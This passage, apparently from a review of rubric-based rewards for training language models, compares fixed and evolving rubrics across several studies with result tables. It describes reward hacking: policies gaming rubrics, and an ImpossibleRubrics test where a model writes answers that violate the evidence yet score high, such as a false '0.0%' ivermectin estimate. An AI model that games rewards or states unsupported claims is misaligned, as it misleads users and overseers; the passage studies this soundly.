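| Constructiveness | How much answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, after the policy revises them using the new one | Criteria that give no useful guidance |

Discrimination is the standard deviation of the scores. If a rubric gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the generator's reward for this part is 0.22, compared with zero if every answer scores 0.9. As the policy improves, easy criteria give its answers similar scores, so the generator gets more reward for writing harder ones. The generator is rewarded for differences between scores, not for low scores, although Ding and colleagues call the training adversarial.

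The alignment and constructiveness rewards both need a physicians' rubric for every training question. The researchers also tried a version without these rubrics, which dropped the alignment reward and used the generator's own rubric to measure how much the revised answers improved. These were the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
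| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, EvoRubrics did well on HealthBench Hard, which resembles the training data. But it made the policy much worse on RaR-Medicine, a medical test whose rubrics come from a different source, and on FollowBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The generator seems to need human criteria to keep it from rewarding habits that help only on questions like those in training.

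The full method did well on all three tests, but those results don't rule out the failure described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. HealthBench Hard measures coverage, and Ding and colleagues don't report appropriateness. They also used the same judge for training and testing. Their policy could write at most 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 in the other study, so it had less room to bury its advice. Each result comes from a single training run, and with Qwen3-8B the lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard was smaller (42.3 against 38.3).

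Ding and colleagues also tested OnlineRubrics. With Qwen3-8B it scored 37.7 on HealthBench Hard, close to the score for fixed rubrics, but with Qwen3-4B only 8.0, far below the untrained model. A difference in method may explain the low score. The original algorithm goes back to the starting rubric each time it adds new criteria for a prompt, whereas Ding and colleagues describe a pool that keeps growing, so old criteria may have stayed in the reward after they stopped being useful.

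### One rubric for everyone or one for each case

A rubric can suit a particular case without changing during training. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comment on scientific papers. It first identifies a weakness and then suggests a revision. They compared several rewards, with GPT-5.4 grading the results:

| Training | Weaknesses: accuracy | Weaknesses: overall | Suggestions: usefulness for revision | Suggestions: overall |
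|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement, one rubric for all papers | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Reinforcement, judge's score without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Reinforcement, a rubric for each case | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The shared rubric was worse than no rubric, and on three of the four measures the policy scored slightly lower after training than before. This fits the earlier result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where generic criteria also did worse than question-specific ones.

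The case-specific rubrics had other advantages. GPT-5.4 wrote each one after reading two reference comments and several of the policy's attempts, so the rubric could target mistakes the policy actually made. Each rubric also had hard constraints, and breaking one reduced the whole reward to zero, however well the policy did on other criteria. Ma and colleagues didn't test these features separately. GPT-5.4 also provided much of the reward and graded the final results, which may have favored this method.

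How a model writes case-specific rubrics also matters. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of prompting Qwen3-32B to write rubrics for creative and professional writing. One asks for a complete rubric at once. The other, which they call mining, has the model list 15 to 20 qualities, merge them into five to eight, and then describe what each score looks like. They call these rubrics dynamic because they differ between requests, but each rubric stays fixed during training.

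The rubrics had three jobs. They selected the examples that the writer imitated, provided the reward for reinforcement, and appeared in the writer's prompt so that it knew what to aim for. Qwen3-4B scored 0.681 on WritingBench before training and 0.725 after imitation without rubrics. With rubrics, it scored:

| Stage | Rubrics written at once | Mined rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 0.719 | 0.816 |
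| After reinforcement | 0.766 | 0.863 |

Mined rubrics led by 0.097 at both the imitation and reinforcement stages, and reinforcement added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. The mined rubrics' advantage therefore came from better examples and better guidance, not from a larger gain during reinforcement, though a higher score may be harder to improve. During imitation, the model did slightly better without the rubrics written at once than with them.

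Four human experts also rated the writing. Their average score for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.546 before training to 0.708 with the full method, so the improvement wasn't limited to AI judges. Zhao and colleagues don't report human ratings for the model trained on rubrics written all at once.

### When a generated rubric rewards a false answer

A rubric written for one case can be wrong about that case. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the evidence can't support the requested conclusion, and an honest answer has to say so. For each task, a certificate lists what an answer may and may not claim. A model that hasn't seen the certificate writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible. The rubric fails if this answer violates the certificate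 but scores at least as high as an honest one.

One task is to give a single number, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and gives no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awards full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence supports no estimate scored 36.

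Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric generators on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 8%, and GPT-5.4-mini the highest, at 26%. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, so a good rubric can handle them. Telling three generators to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, but the best of them still failed on 22% of the difficult tasks.

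The rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same 45 rubrics and the same answers, Claude Opus 5 found a failure in 33% of cases, Gemini-3.8-flash in 67% and GPT-5.6-sol in 76%. Claude Opus 5 was also the checker for the main results, so the rates reported there may be too low.

No policy was trained against these rubrics. Claude Opus 5 could read the rubric and look for weak points, whereas most policies receive only rewards and have to find weak points by trial and error. But a policy gets thousands of attempts, and some methods, such as Writer-R1, also show it the rubric.

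### Fixed and changing rubrics compared

| | Fixed during training | Changing during training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited to what its writer foresaw | Can respond to new faults, if the generator notices them |
| Stability | The same standard throughout | A rising reward may reflect easier criteria |
| Training time for 500 steps in *EvoRubrics* | 33.9 hours | 42.7 hours for OnlineRubrics, 60.5 for EvoRubrics |
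| Inspection | People can read it before training | Most criteria appear only during training |

The clearest advantage of changing the rubric is better coverage. But developers who change it need a separate, fixed test as a stable measure of whether the policy is improving. Repeated requests to the same generator can also produce rubrics of very different quality. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and for 27 tasks, some of the rubrics failed and others didn't. Averaging over several rubrics, as EvoRubrics does, should reduce the effect of a single bad one.

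The training times understate how much slower EvoRubrics is, because it handles four questions per step and the fixed-rubric method handles eight. Per question, EvoRubrics took about 3.6 times as long. Fixed rubrics also take work to produce, especially if physicians have to write them, but EvoRubrics needs those rubrics too.

Changing rubrics are the hardest to inspect because they involve so many criteria. The general training set for OnlineRubrics has 1,500 prompts and about 15,500 human-written criteria. At roughly eight new criteria per prompt in each of three passes through the data, the method would add another 36,000. Yet reading even a few can reveal serious mistakes. In one published EvoRubrics example, a user asks about the warning signs of a dangerous throat swelling. The generated rubric deducts six points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and seven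 for listing specific medical signs.

### Learning to write criteria or just writing new ones

In OnlineRubrics, the rubrics change during training, but the prompted model that writes them does not learn. Prompted models also wrote the training rubrics for Writer-R1 and ActReview and the rubrics that failed in ImpossibleRubrics. These results show how much criteria affect a policy, but not whether reinforcement can teach a model to write better ones.

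Rubric-ARM's generator and judge both learned by reinforcement, so the gains of the policies trained with them don't settle the question either. The generator also stopped learning before those policies began training.

In the most direct test, Ding and colleagues also froze EvoRubrics' generator, so that it wrote rubrics for each question but never learned from the results. The policy did better than with the physicians' fixed rubrics but worse than with the full method. Versions without some or all of the generator's rewards scored between 29.1 and 34.5 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 36.6 for the full method, so training the generator added about 2 to 7.5 points. Reinforcement may not explain the whole gain, because the trained generator's reward drew on the physicians' rubrics, which the frozen generator never had.
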